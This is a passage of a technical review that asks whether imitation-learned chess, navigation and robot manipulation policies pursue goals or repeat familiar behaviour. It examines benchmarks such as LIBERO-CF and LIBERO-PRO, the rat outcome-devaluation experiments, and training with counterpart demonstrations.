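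In the tournament's Chess960 games, the researchers had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for each side, so the network's opening habits cannot explain its losses there. It must have played worse in the middle games that followed from unusual starting arrangements. The two Lichess ratings are harder to compare, because they come from different pools of players and only 100 games each. A player rated 1,571 should score about 6% against opponents who are all rated 2,041, but the network scored 30%, counting draws as half. Either its opponents varied widely in strength, perhaps with some very strong programs among them, or its rating had not settled.

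The network also receives only the current position as input, so it cannot tell when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which ends the game in a draw. On Lichess it drew 41% of its ordinary bullet games (games with very little time per player) but only 14% of its Chess960 bullet games. If it should have won some of the ordinary games it drew, its ordinary rating understates its strength and makes the gap between its two ratings look smaller. The tournament, which shows a real drop in strength, is therefore better evidence of how much the new layouts weaken the network's play.

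Even so, the network ranked above the weakest Stockfish in the Chess960 standings, which no stored sequence of moves could have done. It may have learned to approximate the planner's choices, with less accuracy the further a position is from its training data. Or it may have learned many tactical and positional patterns that are less useful in unfamiliar arrangements. Performance would fall gradually in either case, so the size of the drop does not show which explanation is right.

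### Finding a way through buildings

In navigation, the tester can give the goal explicitly and then vary the route. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning in simulated indoor scenes. The agent saw the scene from its own viewpoint and was given the distance and direction to the goal. The behaviour cloner learned from a shortest-path program's demonstrations on 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each of four scenes. The reinforcement learner, trained with the PPO algorithm, practised on the same pairs and was rewarded for getting closer to the goal.

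Song tested both on pairs from training, on new pairs in the same scenes, and in 14 scenes that neither had seen. The measures were the success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length), which also penalizes detours. SPL is the average score over all runs. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the agent covered, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary has a success rate of 1 and an SPL of 0.5.

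On the training pairs, behaviour cloning reached about 96% in both success rate and SPL, and its SPL was 13 percentage points higher than the reinforcement learner's. The reinforcement learner did better on both measures on new pairs and in new scenes, and it succeeded on 96.75% of new pairs in familiar scenes. Song then gave the cloned policy another 2,000 demonstrations per scene. The cloned policy nearly caught up in SPL but still reached the goal less often.

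The cloned policy's two scores were equal in these tests, which means that it took the shortest path whenever it reached the goal. Song's explanation is that cloning learns what shortest paths look like, while the reinforcement learner can combine parts of earlier journeys, including failed ones, into routes that may be longer but still work. Covariate shift is a simpler explanation. The demonstrations contained no mistakes, so the cloned policy never saw how to recover from one and might get lost after a wrong turn, even if it had been heading for the right goal.

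The reinforcement learner is not a clear example of planning either. Its skill at new routes depended on being given the goal's distance and direction from where it stood. When Song instead gave it the goal as a fixed position on the map, its success rate in a single room fell by 40%, as if it had received no goal.

### New combinations of demonstrated routes

If ordinary cloning has trouble with new routes, one remedy is to add a planner. *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping* (Jacobson and Xue, 2026) presents ZALT, a method that finds junctions where several demonstrations meet or part. It trains cloned policies to travel from one junction to the next. Given a new task, it searches for a chain of junctions from the start to the goal and carries out each stretch in turn. This lets it get from the start of one demonstration to the goal of another.

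The test used a three-dimensional maze with four locked doors, each hiding a diamond and each needing a particular pair of keys. The agent had to collect two diamonds of given colours and put them into a barrel in the right order. Three starting positions and 12 possible goals made 36 tasks, and the researchers provided successful demonstrations for 18 of them. ZALT solved 55% of the other 18, compared with 6% for the best of four alternatives.

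The 6% is weak evidence about whether ordinary imitators pursue goals. It is one success in 18 tasks, by a method that combines behaviour cloning with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. That method solved only two of the 18 tasks for which it had demonstrations, so it had trouble with the maze even when it did not need to find new routes. Jacobson and Xue did not include a plain behaviour-cloning policy, so the comparison does not show how cloning alone would have done.

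ZALT's own result is more informative. It solved 13 of the 18 demonstrated tasks (72.2%), and only about three fewer when it had to combine routes in new ways. The demonstrations therefore held enough information for a learner with a planner to solve many of the new tasks. Knowing the connections between junctions was not enough. ZALT solved nothing when a simple search of the map replaced the component that predicts which junction is likely to come next. It failed partly because it planned impossible steps, such as opening the blue lock with the red key.

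The maze stayed the same throughout, and ZALT plans only with steps between junctions that appear in a demonstration. It can combine these steps into a new route, but if a tester blocked one and opened a new passage beside it, as Tolman and his colleagues did with their rats, ZALT could not plan a route through the new passage.

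## Tests that keep the scene and change the best action

An imitator may fail a test that moves the goal or adds a wall just because the scene is unfamiliar. Testers can avoid this by keeping the scene the same and changing only which action is best. For example, they might place a robot at a table it knows from training, with every object in its usual place, and give it an instruction that nobody demonstrated at that table. If the robot copies what demonstrators did in similar situations, it should repeat the familiar behaviour, because almost everything it observes matches its training. If it pursues the stated goal, it should follow the new instruction.

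### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists had a version of this test for animals decades earlier. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets and also received another food that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then made the rats ill when they ate one of the two foods, so that the rats came to dislike it. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever and counted how often the rats pressed it when no food was delivered.

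Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation. The cage and lever stay the same, and only the value of the pellets changes. A rat that presses to get the pellets should press less once it dislikes them, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on, because pressing never made it ill. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they pressed for did press less than rats that had come to dislike a different food.

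The experimenters withheld food during the test because new learning would have weakened even a habit within the session if each press had produced a pellet that now tasted bad. Pressing also declines when it produces nothing, but this affects every rat, so comparing the rats that disliked the pellets with those that disliked the other food accounts for the decline.

| What drives the pressing | Test with the spoiled pellets | Test without food |
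|---|---|---|
| Habit | Falls gradually, as bad pellets follow presses | As frequent as in the comparison rats |
| Wanting the pellets | Lower from the first press | Lower than in the comparison rats |

The outcome depends on the training, as it did for rats that learned a place or a turn. Rats tend to stay sensitive to devaluation when pressing more often earns proportionately more food. They are more likely to press out of habit when food becomes available only at irregular intervals, so that pressing faster earns little extra.

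The learner must therefore find out that the best action has changed without practising the new action or getting feedback on the old one. This is easy to arrange during the test, because an imitator's network parameters usually stay fixed, but the tester must also ensure that no demonstration paired the new instruction with that scene. A rat can always stop pressing, but a robot may lack the skill to pick up a different object, so the tester has to check for that skill separately.

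### New instructions in known scenes

Fang and colleagues applied this idea to robot policies in a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, which keeps the layouts of the LIBERO scenes and assigns new tasks that the robot could carry out in them. Its 50 tasks form four suites. In the Spatial suite, the target is an object that was only part of the background in training. The Object suite changes which object the robot must pick up, the Long suite puts new targets into multi-step tasks, and the fourth suite uses objects that never appeared in fine-tuning.

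The researchers ran each policy 50 times per task and recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completed the task. They recorded the same two things for the task the robot had learned in that scene. The table gives the results for $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action model that completed the most new tasks of the three in the main comparison.

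| Suite | Touched the named object | Touched the original task's object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 39.3% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 56.9% |
| Object | 11.4% | 68.8% | 5.8% | 66.8% |
| Long | 51.6% | 58.4% | 15.8% | 50.4% |
| Unseen objects | 20.7% | 74.0% | 6.9% | 69.6% |
| Average | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The two touching rates on the Long suite add up to 110%, so the gripper must have touched both objects in some runs. The completion rates are clearer. The robot completed the original task more than four times as often as the new one it had been asked to do.

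The other two models in that comparison did worse on average. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of runs and the original one in 83.6%. A fourth model, X-VLA, did slightly better than $\pi_{0.5}$ on average, touching the named object in 37.3% of runs and completing the new task in 13.8%, but its results varied widely between suites. On the Long suite, it completed the new task in 47.6% of runs and the original task in 9.1%, the reverse of the usual pattern. On the Object suite, it never completed a new task.

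These results fit the earlier finding that $\pi_{0.5}$ still had a 51.7% success rate on the standard tasks when it received no instruction. Fang and colleagues also mapped where the gripper closed across 50 trials. The grasps clustered around the usual object with the training instruction, and most stayed there with no instruction. With a new instruction, they were spread between the usual object and the named one, so the words had some influence, but often not enough to redirect the gripper.

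The researchers then removed the usual object from the Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success across the three models doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, and $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. This partly controls for competence, because the robot could do many of the new tasks without the familiar object there. Poor motor skill therefore cannot explain all of its failures in the full scene, but it could explain some, since $\pi_{0.5}$ still failed in 45.6% of runs after the removal.

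Fang and colleagues conclude that familiar objects act as strong visual attractors. That is plausible, but the higher success rate after removing the familiar object does not show that the policies had begun to follow the instruction. With one object fewer on the table, a policy that reached for any remaining object would also touch the named one more often. A tester could check this by instead removing an object that neither task involves. If that raises the success rate equally, the familiar object does not attract the policies more than other objects do.

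### Turning up the influence of the instruction

Fang and colleagues also developed a method for strengthening a policy's response to instructions, and its results help to show how much the policies use them. At each step, the method computes the movement that the policy would make with the instruction and the movement it would make without one. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

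Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left without an instruction and 4 cm left with one, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. With $\omega = 1.5$, the shift becomes 9 cm, and the arm moves only 1 cm left. If a policy ignored the instruction, the two movements would differ only by random variation, and exaggerating that difference would not make the arm follow the instruction.

For $\pi_{0.5}$, this change raised the rate of touching the named object from 30.8% to 40.5% without further training, but cut completion of the original task from 60.9% to 43.5%. For OpenVLA-OFT, it raised the rate of touching the named object only from 4.7% to 5.8%, even with $\omega = 3$. The two policies therefore seem to fail for different reasons. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction steers the arm towards the right object, but the scene often has a stronger influence. In OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction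 has very little influence to strengthen.

### The same test on a real robot

The researchers repeated the experiment with a real robot arm and $\pi_{0.5}$. In each scene, they trained the policy on 20 demonstrations of one task and, in most scenes, one demonstration each of two other tasks. These single demonstrations relax the rule from the rat experiments, because the policy had seen the new instructions carried out once.

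Even so, the results depended on what the instruction had to distinguish. When three soft drink cans differed only in their labels, the arm went for the requested can in 19 of 20 trials with the less practised instructions. In another test, three identical cups stood in a row, and most of the training had been on the middle one. The arm went to the middle cup in eight of ten trials when the researchers asked for the left cup, and in seven of ten when they asked for the right.

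One scene met the stricter standard because its new targets, a Rubik's cube and a basketball, were absent from the fine-tuning data. The robot picked up the cube in 50% of trials and the basketball in 60%, which is good evidence that the policy can sometimes connect a new instruction to the right object. In four of its five failures with the cube, the robot carried out the familiar behaviour instead.

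The robot also sometimes continued a familiar sequence after completing the request. It was trained to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When asked for the apple alone, it often added the banana. A robot that had understood the request as a goal would have stopped once the apple was on the tray.

### Does the policy ignore its instructions?

Fei and colleagues ran a similar test in LIBERO-Plus and drew a stronger conclusion. They had noticed that rewriting the instructions did little damage to some policies. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 percentage points, compared with 59.9 when they changed the arm's starting position. The policy may have understood language well, or it may have hardly used the instruction. Rewriting an instruction is a nuisance change, so both kinds of policy would pass.

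In scenes from the Object suite, Fei and colleagues changed the instruction and the success condition to name another object already on the table, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in the recordings the arm usually carried out the original task. They conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely.

The paper's results do not show that every model ignores its instructions. Rewriting the instructions lowered the older OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points and $\pi_0$'s by 33.2 points. Drops that large could not have occurred if these policies had ignored the words. The goal-replacement test also covered only the Object suite, where the scene already identifies the task.

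The two groups also disagree about which tasks need an instruction. Fei and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT did significantly worse without one only on the Long suite. Fang and colleagues found that, without instructions, the model still succeeded 85.0% of the time on Long but failed on Goal. Their result is easier to understand, because Goal's tasks share one scene.

A new instruction usually changes the wording as well as the goal, and wording alone can change what a robot does. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested three policies that predict future images along with actions. They described each goal either through the object to be moved ("the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box") or through the other object ("the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle"). In both cases, the robot was supposed to move the mustard. The second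 wording lowered the rate of stable placement by 12.2 percentage points on average. On the mustard task, the robot succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with the first wording and in two with the second.

They also found that checking only the final arrangement can count a run as following the instruction when the robot moved the wrong object. In one run, the cube ended up behind the bowl, as the instruction required, because the robot had moved the bowl. The touching rate that Fang and colleagues used avoids this mistake, though it gives credit for accidental touches.

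One way to control for wording is to compare a reworded instruction with one that sets a new task. Chen and colleagues did this on LIBERO-PRO, after fixing an error that had sent the policy the old instruction. The table shows success over 500 runs in each condition.

| Suite | $\pi_{0.5}$, same task reworded | $\pi_{0.5}$, new task | GR00T-N1.7, same task reworded | GR00T-N1.7, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
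| Spatial | 98.0% | 53.0% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Object | 99.0% | 11.0% | 97.6% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 94.6% | 21.2% | 93.8% | 10.0% |
| Long | 90.8% | 17.0% | 88.4% | 10.2% |

Both policies did well when instructions were reworded, so unfamiliar phrasing is unlikely to explain most of the drop in performance on new tasks. But this does not prove that they understood the instructions. A policy could also do well by matching each instruction to the nearest one from training or, on three of the suites, by using the scene alone.

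### What the arm did instead

Success rates don't show whether a robot that failed ignored the instruction or misused it. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled what $\pi_{0.5}$ did in 381 runs with changed scenes or instructions. In 264 of them (69%), the arm followed a familiar behaviour. It carried out the original task in 200 runs, another demonstrated task in 59, and a mixture of familiar pieces in five. It did, or nearly did, what the change required in 101 runs (27%), and moved with no coherent pattern in the other 16 (4%).

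In the 69 runs on the Object suite, the researchers shifted and exchanged objects but kept the original instruction. They changed the instruction in the other 312. The table breaks these down by what the researchers changed.

| Suite | Part of the instruction changed | Runs | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Mixture | New requirement | No coherent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
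| Goal | Verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal | Object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal | Destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal | Two or more of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal | Cut down to the first step | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | One of the two objects | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long | Destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | Whole instruction | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
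| Spatial | Object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial | Where the object stands | 60 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 5 |
| Spatial | Destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successes come from the row in which the researchers changed the description of where the object stood and moved the object to match, so a familiar movement could still satisfy the request. A familiar movement could also satisfy the request in the 10 cm shifts on the Object suite. In the 291 runs outside these two groups, the policy followed a familiar behaviour in 87% and did what the change required in 10%. These percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose to include, so they do not estimate how often such a robot would fail in everyday use.

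An automatic check supports the labels. Chen and colleagues compared the arm's path in the Goal runs with the recorded demonstrations. In 87 of the 99 usable runs the annotator had marked as a familiar task, the closest demonstration came from the task the annotator had named.

The runs in which the arm performed a different familiar task are the strongest evidence against the claim that policies ignore instructions. All ten Goal tasks begin from the same scene, so a policy that ignored the instruction would behave the same way whatever the request. With the original instructions, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task in 96.4% of runs. With changed instructions, it carried out the original task in 55 of 120 runs and a different demonstrated task in 44. Since the scene had not changed, the new words must have caused the switch, so the policy was using the instruction to pick from behaviours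 it already had.

Unfamiliar words might have confused the policy, causing it to perform a familiar task at random. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 45 of the runs that ended in a different task and examined the internal representation that the action-generating part of the network takes as input. They compared this representation under the changed instruction with the one under each of the ten training instructions, using the same image. The closest match was the task the arm went on to perform in 34 of the 45 cases, when chance would give four or five. Word overlap between the instructions identified the task in 22. The switches were therefore systematic and did not depend only on shared words.

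Replacing this representation also changed where the arm went. In 200 trials on the Object suite, the researchers replaced it at every step with the representation from another task. The arm ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of these trials and in none of the 200 controls. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the substituted representation came from the start of that task and did not update as the arm moved. The representation contained information from both the images and the words, so this experiment shows that it helps to choose the target but does not isolate the instruction's effect.

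Some of the other rows better support the claim that policies ignore instructions. When the researchers named a new destination on the Spatial suite, the arm still put the bowl on the plate in all 30 runs. Every training task in that suite ends that way, so the policy could learn the suite without using the word for the destination. On the Goal suite, where only the instructions distinguished the tasks, they did influence behaviour. This suggests that a policy learns to use the parts of an instruction that made a difference in training.

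GR00T-N1.7's failures on the same 381 runs were more varied. It followed familiar behaviours in 73% of runs, did what the change required in 14%, and moved without a coherent pattern in 13%. On Goal, it met the new requirement in only one of 120 runs and moved without a coherent pattern in more than a quarter.

### Chess without a king to checkmate

A chess network takes no instructions, but a tester can change the rules for winning instead. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* does this with Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture every white pawn. The behaviour-cloned network learned from Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess and never trained on Horde.

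The researchers played the network against five versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a chess program that supports variants, each weakened to a different skill level. The paper's text reports 76 wins for the network in 250 games as Black, but the paper's table of individual results shows 45 wins as Black and 31 as White, for a total of 76 in 500 games. That total matches the 15% score the paper reports, so 45 is almost certainly the right figure for Black. The table below adds up each player's wins from those results. No game ended in a draw.

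| Player | Wins as White (250 games) | Wins as Black (250 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 4 | 208 | 231 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 3 | 167 | 211 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 2 | 100 | 156 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 1 | 77 | 141 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 0 | 40 | 93 |
| Network | 31 | 45 |

The network did better with Black's new objective than with White's familiar one, but this doesn't show that it understood the new objective, because Black is the easier side and every player won more often with it. The network won about 1.5 times as often as Black as it did as White, a smaller advantage than the three weakest versions of Fairy-Stockfish had. The researchers take its play as Black as a sign that it adapted, and argue that it had picked up the idea that capturing pieces is advantageous.

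Capturing pieces already helps in ordinary chess, where a player with more material usually wins. A network that had learned from Stockfish's moves to take undefended pawns would do the same in Horde without any change of goal. The tournament gives no reason to think the network adapted instead. To test this, the researchers could have entered a simple program that captures whenever it safely can. If the network did no better than this program as Black, its wins would be no evidence of a new goal. They could also have looked for positions where capturing a pawn is a mistake in Horde but not in ordinary chess.

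On the website Lichess, the network's Horde rating was 1178, better than 8.4% of players, whereas its ordinary rating was better than 48.5%. The Horde rating is uncertain because it comes from just 50 games, but it is consistent with the network's last-place finish in the tournament.

Poor play as Black is also weak evidence that the network does not pursue a goal. The rats had a chance to learn that the pellets were bad, and the robots received a new instruction, but the network sees only the current position. Although the white king is missing, even a perfect planner whose goal was checkmate could not tell from the position that it was now supposed to capture every pawn, and it would have no king to attack.

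## Experiments that change the demonstrations

When a robot policy repeats a familiar behaviour in a scene that calls for a different one, the cause could be imitation itself or demonstrations that never ruled the behaviour out. To find out which, a researcher can train the same learner twice, on two sets with the same number of demonstrations. In the first set, each instruction always goes with the same movement. In the second, the same instruction calls for different movements in different scenes, so the instruction alone does not determine the movement. If only the learner trained on the first set fails in new scenes, the demonstrations caused the failure.

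### One layout or four

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on a real robot arm. Four objects and a cardboard box stood on a table, and the instruction was always to pick up one of the objects and put it in the box. The standard model learned from 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. Two other models learned from 25 demonstrations per object in each of four layouts: the original, and versions mirrored front to back, left to right, or both ways. All three started from the same $\pi_{0.5}$ model and learned from 400 demonstrations.

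One of the four-layout models drew its demonstrations at random during training. The other learned from pairs of counterparts, demonstrations with the same instruction $\ell$ but different scenes ($s$ and $s'$) and different actions ($a$ and $a'$). Each update to the network minimized the sum of their ordinary imitation losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_\theta(s, \ell, a) + L_\theta(s', \ell, a')\right]$$

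| Test | One layout | Four layouts, random order | Four layouts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Changed appearance | 9/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Objects and box in new positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Unfamiliar can in new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans exchanged | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

One of the mirrored layouts matched the arrangement in the exchange test, so for that row the researchers trained separate versions of the four-layout models without that layout.

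All three models passed the nuisance tests in the second and third rows. They were all trained by imitation on the same number of demonstrations, so neither factor can explain the gap at new positions. With only 40 trials each, the difference between 30 and 35 successes could easily be due to chance.

The four-layout models could do this well without planning, because they had seen each object in several places and a smooth mapping from position to movement might cover the new positions too. The exchange test results are harder to explain that way, because a policy that went to a can's usual place would have picked up the wrong can.

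### Making counterparts from recorded demonstrations

In the LIBERO simulator, Chen and colleagues made counterparts without recording new human demonstrations. They mirrored or shifted the objects' positions, transformed the gripper's recorded path in the same way, and had the simulated arm follow the new path. They kept only the runs that completed the task. The robot's base did not move, so the arm had to bend differently to reach the mirrored points.

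They then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ with and without the counterparts, keeping its language component fixed and using 30,000 updates of 64 examples each. The amount of training was the same in both cases, but the counterparts made the set of demonstrations larger. The table shows success after objects or destinations swapped places, averaged over three training runs.

| Suite | Original demonstrations | Counterparts added, random order | Counterparts added, paired |
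|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| Average | 36.3% | 56.1% | 58.9% |

Most of the gain came from the counterparts, and pairing added a few points on three suites. Success on familiar scenes stayed above 92% throughout. The counterparts helped GR00T-N1.7 less. Its average success on swapped scenes rose from 0.9% to 19.7%, and part of that increase may come from training one model on all four suites instead of one per suite.

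In each suite, the typical test scene was farther from the nearest counterpart than from the nearest original demonstration, so the counterparts were not near copies of the test scenes. But this comparison covers whole layouts, so a single object in a test scene may still have been close to its position in a counterpart.

### More demonstrations of the same kind

Chen and colleagues also trained the standard model on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original demonstrations. Success after a swap barely changed on the Spatial suite (53.6%, 57.4% and 55.4%) or on Goal and Long, but it fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. The fall may be due to chance, since they trained only one model at each size. In every suite, success on swapped scenes and new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below that on familiar scenes.

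Adding reinforcement learning did not close the gap either. The researchers trained the standard model further with a reward, so it could discover new movements, but only on the original scenes and instructions. Its success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, while its results on swapped scenes and new tasks stayed within four points of their starting values. This is evidence that imitation itself is not the cause, because the weakness persisted with reinforcement learning when the scenes did not vary.

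Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied variety and quantity on a larger scale, with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots. They trained policies on single tasks, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and tested them in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and the shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law,

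$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta X^{\alpha}$$

where $X$ is the number of training environments, objects, or pairs of the two, and $\alpha$ is negative. Extra demonstrations of the same pairs soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. With 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs, policies for four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new environments.

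Both studies found that repetition stops helping early, but they varied different things. Lin and colleagues mostly varied the room and the look of the objects, which are nuisance changes. Their policies learned to pour water in an unfamiliar room, but could not learn to choose between tasks because each policy had only one task and received no instruction.

### Variety that made the policy worse

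Chen and colleagues built their first counterparts for the Object suite by mirroring each scene front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the most prominent landmarks in similar parts of the image. These counterparts reduced success on the original tasks from 94.2% to 23.8%. The table shows this and other versions from the same preliminary runs.

| Counterparts added | Familiar scenes | Swapped scenes |
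|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Front to back | 23.8% | 3.0% |
| Left to right | 93.2% | 1.0% |
| All mirrored versions | 29.0% | 12.0% |
| Front to back, plus a shift | 97.4% | 1.6% |
| Both ways, plus a shift | 95.6% | 7.6% |

If two scenes look the same to a network but call for opposite movements, the best it can do is give each movement a probability of one half. A policy that committed to one movement at random would still succeed about half the time. The observed success rate was lower, and the arm may have switched movements partway or blended the two. Moving the landmarks apart in the image, with a left-right mirror or an added shift, prevented the drop in success.

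Advocates of the pattern-matching account can point out that the objects had moved, so a policy that located the named object precisely could have told the scenes apart. The failure suggests that this policy relied on the overall look of the scene. Advocates of inverse planning can answer that a planner with poor vision would also fail. The versions that preserved familiar performance did little for swapped scenes (at most 7.6%), so distinguishable counterparts were not sufficient by themselves. The large gains on Object came later, when the researchers trained one model on all four suites.

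Xing and colleagues also found that more varied demonstrations can hurt generalization. They increased the number of camera viewpoints in a set of LIBERO demonstrations from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The policy's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task.

They reduced a similar fault in their real-robot $\pi_0$ policy, which had learned to associate each of two instructions with its own viewpoint. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success on the two combinations of instruction and viewpoint missing from training rose from 20% to 75%. The new demonstrations did not include those combinations, but they made the viewpoint a less reliable guide to the task. If all four recorded combinations were equally common, Xing and colleagues' measure of the association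 between viewpoint and task would fall from 1 to 0.4.

### What the retrained policy still ignored

Training with counterparts improved the policy's use of some words in the instruction but not others. Chen and colleagues gave new instructions in the Spatial scenes to the official $\pi_{0.5}$ and to a version trained with counterparts. When the instruction named a new destination, the retrained policy put the bowl at the original destination in 3 of 30 runs, compared with 29 for the official one. When the instruction named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl, and the retrained one completed the original task in 70.0% of runs, compared with 73.3% for the official one.

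The researchers attribute this difference to the training data. Across the four suites, the same word for a destination referred to different places, so the policy had to find the destination in the scene. Every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so the object's name never improved the policy's predictions in those scenes.

A pattern matcher would behave this way, since it picks up whichever cues reduce its training error. The inverse-planning account could also explain the behavior if the policy had inferred a narrower goal, such as "put the bowl where the instruction says", which fits every Spatial demonstration. But the policy had also trained on the Goal suite, where the object's name matters. When the researchers changed the object's name there, the policy completed the original task in only 9.1% of runs, compared with 39.4% for the official policy. The policy used the object's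 name in one set of scenes and ignored it in another, which fits the pattern-matching account better.

The official policy in this comparison had a different training recipe, so the counterparts may not explain the whole change. A policy can also abandon the old destination without reaching the new one. In a third of the runs with a new destination, the retrained policy's path was still closest to a demonstration of the original task. In the controlled comparison, counterparts raised success on new Goal tasks from 20.6% to 35.7% but left it at about 22% on new Spatial tasks.

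### Changing the instruction while keeping the view

The complementary method keeps the scene and adds new instructions with new actions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to existing robot recordings. At selected moments, a vision-language model uses the robot's view to generate an instruction for something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with a simple command such as "turn right". A separate policy, trained only to follow simple commands, then generates a short movement.

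They justify this with a bound on how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$ once the robot has seen the view $o$:

$$I(a; \ell \mid o) \geq H(\ell^a \mid o) - H(\ell^a \mid \ell, o)$$

Here $\ell^a$ is the simple command. If each view occurs with only one command, the right side is zero, and a policy may do just as well if it ignores the instruction. If four commands are equally common at a view and the instruction determines which one applies, the right side is 2 bits.

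The researchers tested two arm policies that differed only in whether their training included the invented instructions and movements. With only the relevant objects on the table, the two did about equally well, with 35 and 32 successes in 60 trials. With distracting objects added, the standard policy fell to 19 successes. The paper reports 35 for the other policy, but that policy's results for the six tasks add up to 32.

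With distractors present, the standard policy put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials when asked to, but never succeeded with the pot or the cloth. It looks more like the policy was choosing the plate by default than following the request. The policy with the invented instructions succeeded eight times with the pot, four with the plate and twice with the cloth.

The method helped even though human judges rated only about 70% of the invented instructions and movements as correct. Unlike the 400-demonstration experiment, it also added about 500,000 invented instructions and actions for the arm, so variety and quantity changed together.

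### The same demonstrations, used differently

The outcome depends on how a model is trained as well as on what the demonstrations contain. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, already includes the same instructions in scenes where drawers and switches are in different places. Chen and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on these demonstrations in the usual way and then again in counterpart pairs. In a scene that neither model had seen, the robot completed five tasks in a row in 57.6% of sequences after the usual training and 75.6% after paired training, though they trained only one model each way.

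Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, obtained a larger effect on a real arm. They demonstrated placing each of four coloured cubes on the plate of the same colour, which left 12 mixed combinations undemonstrated. On these combinations, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 9 of 60 trials with ordinary fine-tuning and 43 of 60 with their method, CRAFT, which used the same demonstrations. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the demonstrated combinations.

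CRAFT takes an image from one demonstration and attaches an instruction for a mixed combination, such as putting the yellow cube on the green plate. No recording shows the right action for that pairing, but another demonstration shows someone picking up the yellow cube. CRAFT trains the network's internal summary of the required step to predict the action recorded in that other demonstration when combined with the scene from that demonstration. The method uses knowledge that the plain demonstrations lack, since the engineers assume that every task follows a fixed sequence of steps and a vision-language model labels the current step at each moment.

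Better training may also bring out an ability that the policy already has. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved the target object in 200 runs and blocked parts of $\pi_{0.5}$'s internal connections without retraining it. The instruction can reach the action-generating part of the network either directly or through the image, where the object's name is linked to its location. The unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to none, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So $\pi_{0.5}$ was already using the object's current location, but the direct route often sent the arm to the old one.

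The researchers then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second, which raised success on the Object swaps from 16.6% to 40.8%. Chen and colleagues reached the same 40.8% by retraining all of $\pi_{0.5}$ with counterparts, so on this suite retraining may have mostly taught the policy to use visual information it already had. On the Spatial suite, retraining reached 72.8%, against 52.4% for adjusting the routes. In the older $\pi_0$, blocking either route never made the policy reach for the moved object, so that policy would probably have to learn to find it.

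## What a failed test shows

An imitator that goes to the old place after the tester moves the cup may not be pursuing any goal. Alternatively, it may never have received the new instruction, it may lack the skill for the new task, or the demonstrations may have fitted a different goal. The tester has to control for these possibilities before treating the failure as evidence against goal inference.

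### When the change never reaches the learner

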